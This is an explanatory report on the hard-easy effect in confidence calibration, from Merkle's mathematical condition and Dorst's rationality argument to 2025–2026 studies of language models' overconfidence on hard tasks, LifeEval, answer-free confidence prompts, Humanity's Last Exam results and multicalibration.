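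Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 test of 500 questions avoided the overlap problem by fixing difficulty in advance, so luck with the answers couldn't decide which questions counted as hard. They found a ratio of 0.37 for untrained people, which is equivalent to a slope of −0.63 for the gap. In Juslin and colleagues' model, the ends of the scale produce a slope of −0.22, and removing that would leave about −0.41. The calculation is rough, because it applies an estimate from one set of people to another, but it suggests that measurement doesn't account for the whole effect.

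### The condition for a hard-easy effect

In 2009, Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears. Let d be the share correct on a test and f the average confidence, so that the gap is f − d. A hard-easy effect across several tests means that d and the gap have a negative covariance. This is the covariance of d and f minus the variance of d. With r for the correlation between d and f, it equals

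r × sd(f) × sd(d) − sd(d)² = sd(d) × [r × sd(f) − sd(d)]

Since sd(d) is positive whenever the tests differ in accuracy, the sign depends on the bracket. The effect appears if and only if

r × sd(f) < sd(d)

Dividing both sides by sd(d) turns the left side into r × sd(f) / sd(d), which is the slope b of the best straight line for predicting confidence from accuracy. The condition is therefore b < 1, so a hard-easy effect appears whenever average confidence rises by less than one point for each added point of accuracy. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, this happens whenever confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test, as it usually does.

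Very different judges meet this condition. Merkle mentions the occasional student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in 3 minutes. That student's confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so b is zero. The opposite extreme is a judge whose confidence in each answer equals its true chance of being right. This judge's score on any one test is its average confidence plus luck. Subtracting the score from the average confidence leaves luck with the sign reversed, so good luck makes the judge look underconfident.

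Merkle also considered judges between these extremes, with calibrated beliefs and random error. If their chances of being right are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, the hard-easy effect appears whenever the variance of the error is below 0.167. Estimates of this variance from real experiments range from 0.015 to 0.03. Merkle concludes that almost every judge will show the effect and that its presence is no evidence of how good a judge is.

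This is right that the effect exists but wrong about its size. Merkle's model draws every test from the same pool of questions, so tests differ in difficulty only by chance. When some tests are truly harder than others, a calibrated judge and a careless one can have very different slopes.

### A straight line for confidence

The slope is more useful together with the level of confidence. A simple model of both is the line

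f = a + b·d

where b is how much confidence responds to accuracy and a sets its overall level. The gap is then f − d = a − (1 − b)·d. If b is 1, the gap is a at every level of difficulty, and subtracting a from the judge's confidence would remove it. If b is below 1, the gap shrinks as accuracy rises and reaches zero at the crossover:

d = a / (1 − b)

A judge with a = 0.45 and b = 0.4 has a crossover of 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. On tasks it gets right half the time, its average confidence is 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65, so it is 15 points overconfident. On tasks it gets right 95 percent of the time, its average confidence is 0.83, so it is 12 points underconfident.

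Two judges can have the same crossover but differ greatly in how miscalibrated they are. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.8, the crossover is also 0.75, but the judge is only 5 points overconfident at 50 percent accuracy.

The table applies the model to the studies described earlier. The first three rows are based on the slopes and crossovers that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported. The last is based on Moore and Healy's easy and hard quizzes, with scores converted to shares. The figures are approximate because each line is based on only two levels of difficulty.

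| Group | a | b | Crossover | Gap at 50% correct | Gap at 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 0.49 | 0.37 | 78% | +18 | −8 |
| People trained in calibration | 0.44 | 0.30 | 63% | +9 | −19 |
| Calibration researchers | 0.23 | 0.60 | 58% | +3 | −13 |
| Quiz takers estimating their scores | 0.09 | 0.88 | 71% | +3 | −2 |

The trained group's line is the flattest of the four, so on an easier test this group would have done worse than people with no training.

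The quiz takers have by far the steepest line, perhaps partly because they estimated a total score instead of their confidence in each answer. Similarly, Merkle notes that Gigerenzer and colleagues' participants were fairly accurate at guessing how many questions they had got right on tests of varying difficulty, even though their confidence in single answers was less accurate.

The line is only a summary. It doesn't show how confidence varies among tasks of equal difficulty, and it can't be accurate where it predicts confidence outside the scale.

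### Whether rational judges show the effect

If a calibrated judge can show a hard-easy effect, the effect alone can't prove that people are irrational. The philosopher Kevin Dorst develops this argument in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), using the example of an urn with 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed ones. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. A rational person is 60 percent confident of heads on each toss, but the coin will land heads either every time or never, so this person is certain to be miscalibrated.

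Unlike in this case, a person taking an ordinary test can get some questions right and others wrong. Before the test, an observer who knows no more than a rational test-taker should expect about 80 percent of the answers that person gives with 80 percent confidence to be right. Learning the overall score changes that expectation, because a low score is probably due in part to bad luck that the person could not have taken into account. The observer should therefore expect even a rational person to look overconfident on a test that turned out hard and underconfident on one that turned out easy.

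Dorst simulated this with an expert who can read the exact bias of any coin. The biases ranged from 50 to 100 percent, and the expert's confidence in each toss equaled the coin's bias. Across all trials, the expert was perfectly calibrated. But average confidence was 72.7 percent in trials where 60 percent of the guesses were right, and 77 percent in trials where 90 percent were right, so it rose only about 0.14 points for each point of accuracy. As in the table of four people, this happened because accuracy differed between trials mostly by luck.

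To see whether real people fit this account, Dorst asked 200 Americans which of two cities was larger. Each person got 20 pairs drawn at random from the 20 largest American cities. Dorst then sorted the questions by whether more or less than 75 percent of the answers were right.

| Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% | −7.4 |
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% | +29.9 |
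| All | 79.8% | 68.0% | +11.8 |

The simulated expert's accuracy rose more steeply with confidence than the participants' did. Dorst concludes that if the simulation describes the test correctly, real people fell well short of perfect rationality. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 30 points to the expert's confidence brought the simulated curves close to the human ones.

Even then, luck couldn't explain why participants did so badly on the hard questions. They got 45.2 percent right, which is worse than guessing, while only 183 of 8 million simulated trials had a score of 51.5 percent or lower. What they knew must have misled many of them. For example, someone might wrongly think that Seattle has more people than San Jose.

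Dorst therefore tried a simulation in which the evidence about a whole subject can be misleading. The expert still reads each coin correctly, but the coins in a given batch come up heads more or less often than their markings imply. This version fitted the data well with smaller random errors (15 points). Dorst adopted it only after seeing the results and warns readers not to put much weight on the fit.

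*Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst 2020), an earlier draft, shows how much the assumption matters. When questions were random, only about 0.06 percent of simulated tests had scores as low as 60 percent. With misleading batches of questions, 17.5 percent of tests scored below 60 percent. Dorst also simulated a test writer who discards questions until the test is as hard as intended. The draft's own informal survey involved this kind of selection, which the ecological argument describes, because Dorst threw out questions after guessing them correctly. The 50 people who took the survey averaged 64 percent confidence and got 44 percent right.

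Dorst shows that a hard-easy effect doesn't prove people are irrational. The argument doesn't establish that they are rational either, because a model that allows for both misleading evidence and random error can fit many patterns. The miscalibration can still do harm, because someone with misleading evidence about city sizes may be reasoning perfectly well but will be overconfident again on the next set of questions about cities. Dorst accepts that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong past judgments were and how to improve on them.

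### Luck and a stable slope

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a judge needs to know whether its error will recur, and longer tests help to show this. Let V be the variance in true accuracy between tests. If a judge's chances of success are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, luck adds a variance of about 0.167/n to its score on n questions. For a calibrated judge, the measured slope of confidence on accuracy will then be about

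b = V / (V + 0.167/n)

In the table, V is 0.01, so true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across tests. The table compares a calibrated judge with one whose average confidence really changes only half as much as its true accuracy.

| Questions per test | Measured slope, calibrated judge | Measured slope, judge with a true slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
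| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

With 20 questions per test, the calibrated judge looks about as unresponsive to difficulty as the other judge really is. With 2,000, the calibrated judge's hard-easy effect almost disappears, while the other judge's slope is close to its true value. If the tests don't differ in true difficulty at all, V also shrinks as they get longer, and the calibrated judge's slope stays low. But the scores then converge, so there are no hard and easy tests left to compare.

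Chance error in measured accuracy is no reason to distrust the judge. Suppose a calibrated judge is 75 percent confident on average but gets only 60 percent of 20 tasks right through bad luck. The best forecast of its accuracy on the next 20 tasks is still 75 percent, and lowering its confidence by 15 points would make it underconfident.

A stable slope below 1 leads to bad decisions, whether or not it counts as irrational. The judge with a = 0.45 and b = 0.4 reports an average confidence of 65 percent on tasks that it gets right half the time. An owner who gives it 100 such tasks should expect 50 failures, but its confidence implies only 35, and the same gap will recur in the next 100.

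Good overall calibration doesn't rule out a hard-easy pattern. Suppose a judge gets equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, succeeds at 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, and always reports 50 percent confidence. Its gap and its ECE are both zero, but its slope is also zero, and it is 40 points overconfident on the hard tasks. An owner who checked only the average would find nothing wrong until the share of hard tasks rose.

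To tell a real hard-easy pattern from one produced by luck, researchers have to measure difficulty on separate answers from the ones they use to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. This is awkward with people, who remember questions they have seen. A language model can attempt the same task a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts, which gives a much better estimate of how hard the task is for that model.

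## Whether language models show a hard-easy pattern

A language model can become more overconfident as tasks get harder without being underconfident on easy ones. In the straight-line model, this happens when b is below 1 and the crossover is at or above 100 percent accuracy. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that overconfidence grew with difficulty in nearly every model tested. Their results differ on whether models are underconfident on easy tasks.

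### Overconfidence on harder and easier tests

In May 2026, Michael and colleagues published a preregistered study of eleven models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all from 2024 or 2025. The models answered six sets of questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. Their confidence averaged 88 percent, and 79 percent of their answers were right. Pooling the published results for each model and test gives about 81 percent confidence and 72 percent accuracy, the same 9-point gap.

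The table gives the average of the eleven models on each test.

| Test | Task | Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia, four options | 995 | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage, four options | 173 | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the law school admission test, five options | 86 | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |
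| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 751 | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a given answer is right | 1,790 | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |

On the two easiest tests, SciQ and SAT-EN, ten of the eleven models were underconfident, all but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. On the logic puzzles, the models were overconfident by 25 points on average. Chance can't explain that gap, because even with 86 questions a model's score has a standard error of only about 5 points.

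HaluEval doesn't belong in this comparison because its accuracy figure doesn't measure difficulty. The models judged prepared answers, 52.1 percent of which were correct, and Michael and colleagues counted that share as every model's accuracy. A model that spotted every false answer would therefore get the same accuracy figure as one that spotted none.

On the four ordinary tests, accuracy ranged from 59 to 96 percent, but average confidence ranged only from 82 to 92 percent. Confidence was 10 points higher on BoolQ than on SAT-EN, even though the models got fewer BoolQ questions right. Difficulty can't explain that, so the subject or the format must also have mattered.

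The logic puzzles were hard for some models and easy for others. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95 to 97 percent right, with average confidence of 94 percent. The other seven models averaged 37 percent accuracy and 78 percent confidence. Accuracy was 59 points lower in the weaker group, but confidence was only 16 points lower. Comparing strong and weak models on one test is closer to Kruger and Dunning's design than to a test of the hard-easy effect, but confidence again varied much less than accuracy.

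The study's findings on difficulty are somewhat tentative because Michael and colleagues decided to compare the tests by difficulty only after seeing the results. They also kept only questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86 and may have changed how hard the set was.

Also in May 2026, Bhattacharyya and colleagues reported results for twelve models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection of varied tasks, and the hard ones from benchmarks on which leading models still struggled. All twelve models had a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on the hard tasks, where it averaged 42 points, compared with 20 on the standard tasks. Only Claude was underconfident on the standard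 tasks, by 2.5 points, and it was 20 points overconfident on the hard ones.

The team rescaled each model's ratings so that its lowest became 0 and its highest became 1, so these gaps don't compare stated probabilities with accuracy. If a model used only ratings from 7 to 10, an 8 would count as 33 percent confidence. The size and sign of the gaps depend partly on this rescaling. The increase in the gap from standard to hard tasks is more trustworthy, because rescaling magnifies any drop in confidence, which tends to hide a hard-easy pattern. This assumes that the team rescaled both sets of ratings in the same way.

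The models also rated how much effort each task took. If low effort counts as high confidence, the average gap is zero on the standard tasks and 13 points on the hard ones. Asking about effort removed much of the overconfidence, but all twelve models still had a larger gap on the hard tasks.

### A test with known odds

Comparing tests mixes up difficulty with subject and format. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question works as follows:

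1. The prompt gives a person's sex, an age that the person has reached, and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
2. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within the margin.
3. The researchers calculate the true probability from a life table, which lists how many people survive to each age.
4. They subtract the true probability from the stated one.

One of their sample questions is about an American man who has lived to at least 25, with a margin of 5 years. The sample reply guesses 78 with 35 percent confidence, so it is right if he dies at any age from 73 to 83. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, of every 100,000 boys born, 97,963 reach 25, 64,379 reach 73 and 35,557 reach 84. The true probability is therefore

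(64,379 − 35,557) / 97,963 = 0.294

and the reply is 5.6 points overconfident. The best possible guess is 85, which has a 34.7 percent chance of being within 5 years. The question's difficulty is one minus that chance, or 0.653. With a guess of 85, a stated confidence of 35 percent would have been almost exactly right, so the error in this reply comes from the guess. The margin has a large effect on the odds. A guess of 78 has an 8.1 percent chance of being within 1 year and an 85.8 percent chance of being within 20.

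With a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2 percent confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6 percent. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5 percent, and the true probability was 92.0 percent. A straight line through these two points has a slope b of 0.56 and a crossover at 66 percent. The slope is similar to the one for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's calibration researchers, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

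Using a life table also removes luck from the measurement. On an ordinary test of 200 questions, a model with a 50 percent chance on each would get scores that vary by about 3.5 percentage points through luck. LifeEval gives each guess its exact probability of being right and takes difficulty from the life table rather than from the model's answers, so an unlucky score can't produce a hard-easy pattern. The ends of the confidence scale can still contribute to one, because random errors in confidence have much more room above 9.6 percent than below it.

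### Reasoning models and memorized tables

Michael and colleagues also measured how fast each model's gap grew with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.168 for models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.732 for the others, which they called chat models. Making a question 10 points harder therefore added about 2 points of overconfidence in reasoning models and 7 in chat models. If accuracy changes point for point with the best achievable score, this slope equals 1 − b, so b is about 0.83 for reasoning models and 0.27 for chat models.

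Life tables are public, so a model may have memorized them in training. To check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of specific table values in each model's written reasoning. It found strong evidence of recall in 22 percent of replies, weak evidence in 27 percent and none in 51 percent. The table shows the slope for all questions and for those without evidence of recall.

| Model | Type | Slope, all questions | Slope, no evidence of recall (questions) | Replies with strong evidence |
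|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 0.996 | 0.990 (731) | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 0.941 | 0.896 (252) | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 0.874 | 0.875 (238) | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.782 | 0.768 (709) | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | chat | 0.604 | 0.598 (706) | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 0.327 | 0.264 (483) | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 0.192 | 0.238 (261) | 34.9% |
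| o3 | reasoning | 0.189 | 0.412 (36) | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 0.180 | 0.177 (692) | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0.092 | 0.080 (35) | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.053 | 0.053 (45) | 71.5% |

The two models with the best results often seemed to recall the table, and too few of their replies were free of recall to show how they would do without it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because it had a slope of 0.177 on 692 questions with no sign of recall, far below GPT-4o's 0.598. Recall therefore probably doesn't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage. The check for recall is imperfect, because the judge was one of the models tested and a model can use a memorized number without mentioning it.

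LifeEval may also make models look more responsive to difficulty than they would be elsewhere. Each prompt states the margin, which indicates how hard the question is, whereas a request to repair a database has no such label. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could identify the hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the models had rated easy.

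### Asking for confidence without an answer

The way a researcher asks a model for its confidence can change how strongly that confidence varies with difficulty. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level.

When a prompt asked for an answer and a confidence together, confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Claude 3 Sonnet got 90 percent of the high-school biology questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2 points, and 29 percent of the expert physics questions, with an ECE of 56 points. If all of the calibration error in physics was overconfidence, the model's average confidence on those questions was about 84 percent. Its confidence would then have been less than 10 points lower in physics than in biology,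 while its accuracy was 61 points lower.

Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer interferes with estimating confidence, so they separated them. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, one prompt shows the model ten questions and asks how many it can answer correctly before it attempts them. A separate prompt asks for the answers.

Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, this lowered the ECE from 23 to 13 points for GPT-4o, from 27 to 14 for Llama and from 33 to 14 for Claude. The published table swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude, so these figures come from its individual results. The improvement was on hard questions. For Claude, the ECE fell from 56 to 17 points on expert physics but rose from 4 to 17 on college biology, where the model got almost 90 percent right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may cause underconfidence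 on easy tasks.

Lower confidence overall could produce both changes without making the model more sensitive to difficulty. Xu and colleagues found a clearly steeper response only in GPT-4o. They also tested it on factual questions without answer options, using 100 from each of two sets.

| Question set | Prompt | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions-open | Answer and confidence together | 77% | 74% |
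| NaturalQuestions-open | Confidence without an answer | 75% | 74% |
| SimpleQA | Answer and confidence together | 87% | 31% |
| SimpleQA | Confidence without an answer | 25% | 36% |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o was more confident on the set that was harder for it. With the answer-free prompt, its confidence was 50 points lower on the harder set and its accuracy only 38 points lower, the reverse of a hard-easy pattern. This result comes from one older model and 200 questions, but it shows that a prompt can change the direction of the pattern as well as its size.

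A label such as "expert" is also a poor measure of difficulty. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o got 69 percent of the expert biology questions right but only 59 percent of the college chemistry questions.

### Why some models are underconfident on easy tasks

Most of the models Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on easy tests, but only one of Bhattacharyya and colleagues' models was underconfident on standard tasks. This may be partly because the standard tasks weren't easy enough. In the first study, the models were underconfident on tests where they scored 94 and 96 percent, but overconfident on BoolQ, where they scored 82 percent. The standard tasks in the second study include unscrambling words and finding checkmate in one move, and some of the twelve models are small. Many may therefore have scored below the accuracy at which they switch from overconfidence to underconfidence.

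The prompts also differed. In SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, models divided 100 percent among the answer options, so any probability they gave to the alternatives lowered their confidence in the chosen answer. In BoolQ, as in the second study, they gave a single number. Dividing the probability may encourage underconfidence, but it isn't enough on its own, because models were still severely overconfident on the LSAT-AR logic puzzles.

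Models also differ when the prompt stays the same. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, tested four OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and on GSM8k, a set of easy math problems. The last two columns apply the straight-line model to their results.

| Model | Hard test: confidence | Hard test: correct | Easy test: confidence | Easy test: correct | b | Crossover |
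|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93% | 8.0% | 100% | 96.4% | 0.08 | none |
| o3-mini | 96% | 13.4% | 100% | 96.2% | 0.05 | none |
| o4-mini | 77% | 18.1% | 99% | 96.9% | 0.28 | about 100% |
| o3 | 55% | 20.3% | 84% | 96.7% | 0.38 | 76% |

All four models were far more overconfident on the hard test, but only o3 was underconfident on the easy one. o3's slope and crossover are close to those of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants. The other three models were so confident overall that their accuracy could hardly exceed their confidence.

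The results for o3 also depend on the prompt. When Han and colleagues also asked the models to explain their confidence, o3 gave no explanations, but its average confidence on the easy test rose from 84 to 90 percent with no real change in accuracy.

Michael and colleagues' results show the same difference between models. The model o3 was underconfident on five of the six tests, though by only 0.1 points on LifeEval, while Llama 3.1 8B was overconfident on all six. Much of the disagreement about easy tasks therefore seems to come from differences in overall confidence between models and prompts. These differences have much less effect on whether overconfidence grows with difficulty.

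### Comparisons with people

Xu and colleagues concluded that models respond less to difficulty than people do, after comparing their models with the participants in Moore and Healy's quizzes. The comparison favors the people in some ways. The original quiz questions weren't available, so the models answered different ones. The people estimated their scores after taking the quiz, while models tested with the answer-free method estimate theirs beforehand. People might also have looked less responsive if the comparison had used their confidence in single answers.

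A fairer comparison gives people and models the same task, as Cash and colleagues did with their sketches. People found the task moderately difficult, but Gemini 1.5 Flash afterward overestimated its own score by 67 points. This is an extreme case of a model failing to detect that a task is hard for it.

GRACE, a benchmark by Yoo Yeon Sung and colleagues, compares the calibration of models and people. It varies difficulty by changing how much context a question gives. Michael and colleagues object that nobody knows how much each piece of context changes the difficulty, which makes it hard to measure a slope.

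Don Moore has run another direct comparison of people and models. Both guess other people's survey answers, as in the game show *Family Feud*, and then estimate their own and others' scores. The estimates separately measure overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, outsiders could submit forecasts of the results until November 30, 2026.

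### Very hard tests

Most published calibration results for recent models on very hard questions come from Humanity's Last Exam. Scale's leaderboards report accuracy and a calibration error based on stated confidence. Like ECE, this error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but it is calculated by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averaging them, and taking the square root, so large gaps count for more.

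In *Humanity's Last Exam* results from May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46.4 percent right with a calibration error of 51 points. Underconfidence can hardly explain that error, because a model that gets 46 percent right can be at most 46 points underconfident on average. The same reasoning points to overconfidence in Claude Opus 4.7, which got 36.2 percent right with an error of 47 points. GPT-5.4 Pro got 44.3 percent right with an error of 38 points, which could reflect either overconfidence or underconfidence.

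Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in calibration error. On Scale Labs' late-2026 *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the model just above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46.5 percent right with a calibration error of only 20. The leaderboard lists an accuracy score for Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest entries, but no calibration error.

The way the exam's questions were chosen makes overconfidence more likely. Several leading models had to fail a question before human reviewers considered it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Like a quiz full of surprising answers, this process favors questions on which a model's usual cues fail. Scale Labs reports that early models got less than 10 percent right and had calibration errors above 80 points, but the selection explains part of both numbers. Later models weren't used to select the questions, so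 their results are better evidence, although a question that misleads one model may also mislead its successors. Mistakes in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because confident correct answers are marked wrong. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a cleaned-up version of the exam.

A model with a lower calibration error isn't necessarily better at identifying its mistakes. On the exam, o3's calibration error was 34 points with its stated confidence and 36 when Han and colleagues replaced that confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100. For o1, the error was 83 with its stated confidence and 45 with random numbers. So o3 did much better than o1, but not significantly better than random numbers. Its confidence was spread almost evenly over the scale and had no strong relation to whether its answers were right.

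### When tasks become easy faster than confidence adjusts

Tests that were very hard for language models in 2025 are no longer so hard. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 got 80 percent right on a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. If confidence rises more slowly than accuracy as models improve, overconfidence on a given set of tasks will shrink and then turn into underconfidence.

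The straight line from LifeEval gives a rough size for this effect. At 50 percent accuracy, it implies 57 percent confidence, a gap of +7 points. If a new model succeeds at 90 percent of the same tasks and follows the same line, its confidence will be 79 percent, a gap of −11 points. If its confidence stays at 57 percent, the gap will be −33 points.

Some evidence suggests that this has begun. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) compared older and newer models on a web search benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku were overconfident, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were underconfident. When GPT-5.4 reported 25 percent confidence, it succeeded 75 percent of the time. Kirgis suggests that developers noticed the earlier overconfidence and overcorrected, but it may also be that accuracy rose while confidence lagged behind. Only overcorrection would lower confidence on tasks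 of every difficulty, including those the model still usually fails.

Results on *Humanity's Last Exam* show less sign of a change. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam got 25.3 percent right with a calibration error of 50. By late 2026, the leader got 54.8 percent right with an error of 39. Higher accuracy alone could have produced the smaller error, because it lowers the maximum possible average overconfidence, from 75 points at 25 percent accuracy to 45 points at 55 percent.

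People also give better models harder work. Suppose an agent's confidence follows the LifeEval line, and its owner gives it equal numbers of routine database changes and new kinds of repair. It now gets 90 percent of the routine changes right, but only 30 percent of the repairs. It will be about 11 points underconfident on the routine changes and 16 points overconfident on the repairs. On average it will be less than 3 points overconfident, which hides both errors. With a single confidence threshold, the agent may ask about changes it could safely make alone and act too readily on the repairs.

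## How calibration differs between domains of equal difficulty

A model that is more overconfident about case law than about database repair may find case law harder. If so, a better model that finds case law easier should be less overconfident about it, but if the cause is something else about the subject, the overconfidence may remain.

Comparing domains at equal accuracy separates the effect of domain from the effect of difficulty. If no two domains have the same accuracy, a researcher can fit a straight line predicting confidence from accuracy across all domains and measure how far each domain is from it. In a domain well above the line, the model is more confident than the domain's difficulty explains.

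The table shows two invented models, each answering 100 questions about case law and attempting 100 database repairs.

| Model | Domain | Confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Case law | 70% | 50% | +20 |
| A | Database repair | 70% | 90% | −20 |
| B | Case law | 90% | 70% | +20 |
| B | Database repair | 50% | 70% | −20 |

Both models average 70 percent confidence and get 70 percent right, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy is zero for both. Model A's expected calibration error (ECE) is also zero, because it has 70 percent confidence in each of its 200 results and 140 of them are right. Model B's ECE is 20 points, which shows that it is miscalibrated but not that its overconfidence is in case law.

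Domain affects only Model B. Model A reports the same confidence whatever the task, and would be just as wrong about easy and hard questions within a single subject.

### Subjects at the same accuracy

Jonsson and Allwood's Swedish students were more overconfident in reasoning than in vocabulary at the same accuracy, so domain affected their calibration separately from difficulty.

Michael and colleagues' results for eleven language models allow a similar check. The table uses one line fitted to the average confidence and accuracy on their four ordinary tests. The line, f = 0.81 + 0.07d, is almost flat.

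| Test | Share correct | Average confidence | Confidence on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96.2% | 91.0% | 88.3% | +2.7 |
| SAT-EN (reading passages) | 94.4% | 82.0% | 88.2% | −6.2 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82.0% | 92.4% | 87.3% | +5.1 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 58.6% | 84.0% | 85.6% | −1.6 |

The most useful comparison is between science trivia and reading passages, where accuracy differed by less than 2 points but confidence differed by 9 points. Both tests had four options and asked models to divide 100 percent among them, so the answer format can't explain the difference. Chance probably can't either, since the standard error of accuracy on the 173 reading questions is only about 2 points.

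Something about reading passages therefore seems to lower confidence by more than their difficulty justifies. The subject may not be the reason, because the reading questions also came with a long text, while the science questions mostly tested recall. BoolQ's position above the line is weaker evidence, since confidence was measured differently on that test. With only four points, it is also hard to distinguish a real departure from the line from chance.

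### Questions with several right answers

Questions in some domains can have more correct answers than questions in others, and this can look like a difference in calibration. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,000 questions for *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. The questions covered six domains (awards, political offices, regions, mathematics, rivers and languages), and each had one, two, four or six correct answers. For example, a model asked for a winner of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics could correctly answer Martin Perl or Frederick Reines.

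The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over the six domains. Agreement is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the main one.

| Correct answers per question | Share correct | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 94.8% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 94.7% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 93.1% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 92.3% | 35.9% |

Having more possible correct answers made questions easier but lowered agreement between the model's answers, because it alternated between correct ones. As the number of correct answers rose, confidence measured by agreement went from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it, while stated confidence went from 47 points above accuracy to 31 points above. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depended more on how confidence was measured than on the number of correct answers.

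Many different scripts can repair a database, but a question about which case established a rule may have only one answer. If an owner measures an agent's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree, the agent could seem underconfident about repairs and well calibrated about case law, even if it knows both equally well.

Across the six domains, Llama 3.1 70B was mostly more confident where it was more accurate, however many correct answers the questions had. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy largely to how they built the questions. All six domains used the same sentence pattern, but a question about rivers might accept any country that one of three rivers flows through, while a question about awards required matching a person to a range of years. These results are consistent with the model responding to difficulty the same way in every domain, though they don't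 rule out smaller differences between domains.

### Multicalibration

An owner who wants to rely on a model in several domains needs its confidence to be well calibrated in each. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is calibration that holds within each of many overlapping groups of cases as well as on average. For example, a question about medical regulation counts toward both medicine and law.

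Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, define the error of a predictor f in a group g as

K(f, g) = Σ Pr(f = v | g) × (v − Pr(correct | f = v, g))²

The sum runs over every confidence level v that the predictor uses. For each level, it takes the gap between confidence and accuracy within the group, squares it, and weights it by the share of the group's cases at that level. The predictor is approximately multicalibrated if, for every group,

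K(f, g) ≤ α / μ(g)

where μ(g) is the group's share of all cases and α is a small tolerance. The limit is looser for smaller groups. With a tolerance of 0.001, a domain with 10 percent of the cases can have a typical error of 10 points, and a domain with 1 percent of the cases an error of 32 points. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare kinds of work, such as code in a little-used programming language.

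Fitting a multicalibrated predictor requires a set of past answers, each with its confidence, its groups and whether it was right. The basic method is a loop:

1. For every combination of a group and a confidence level v, find u, the share of those answers that were right.
2. Multiply (v − u)² by the share of all answers that the combination contains.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and change its confidence from v to u.
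4. Repeat until every group's error is within the limit.

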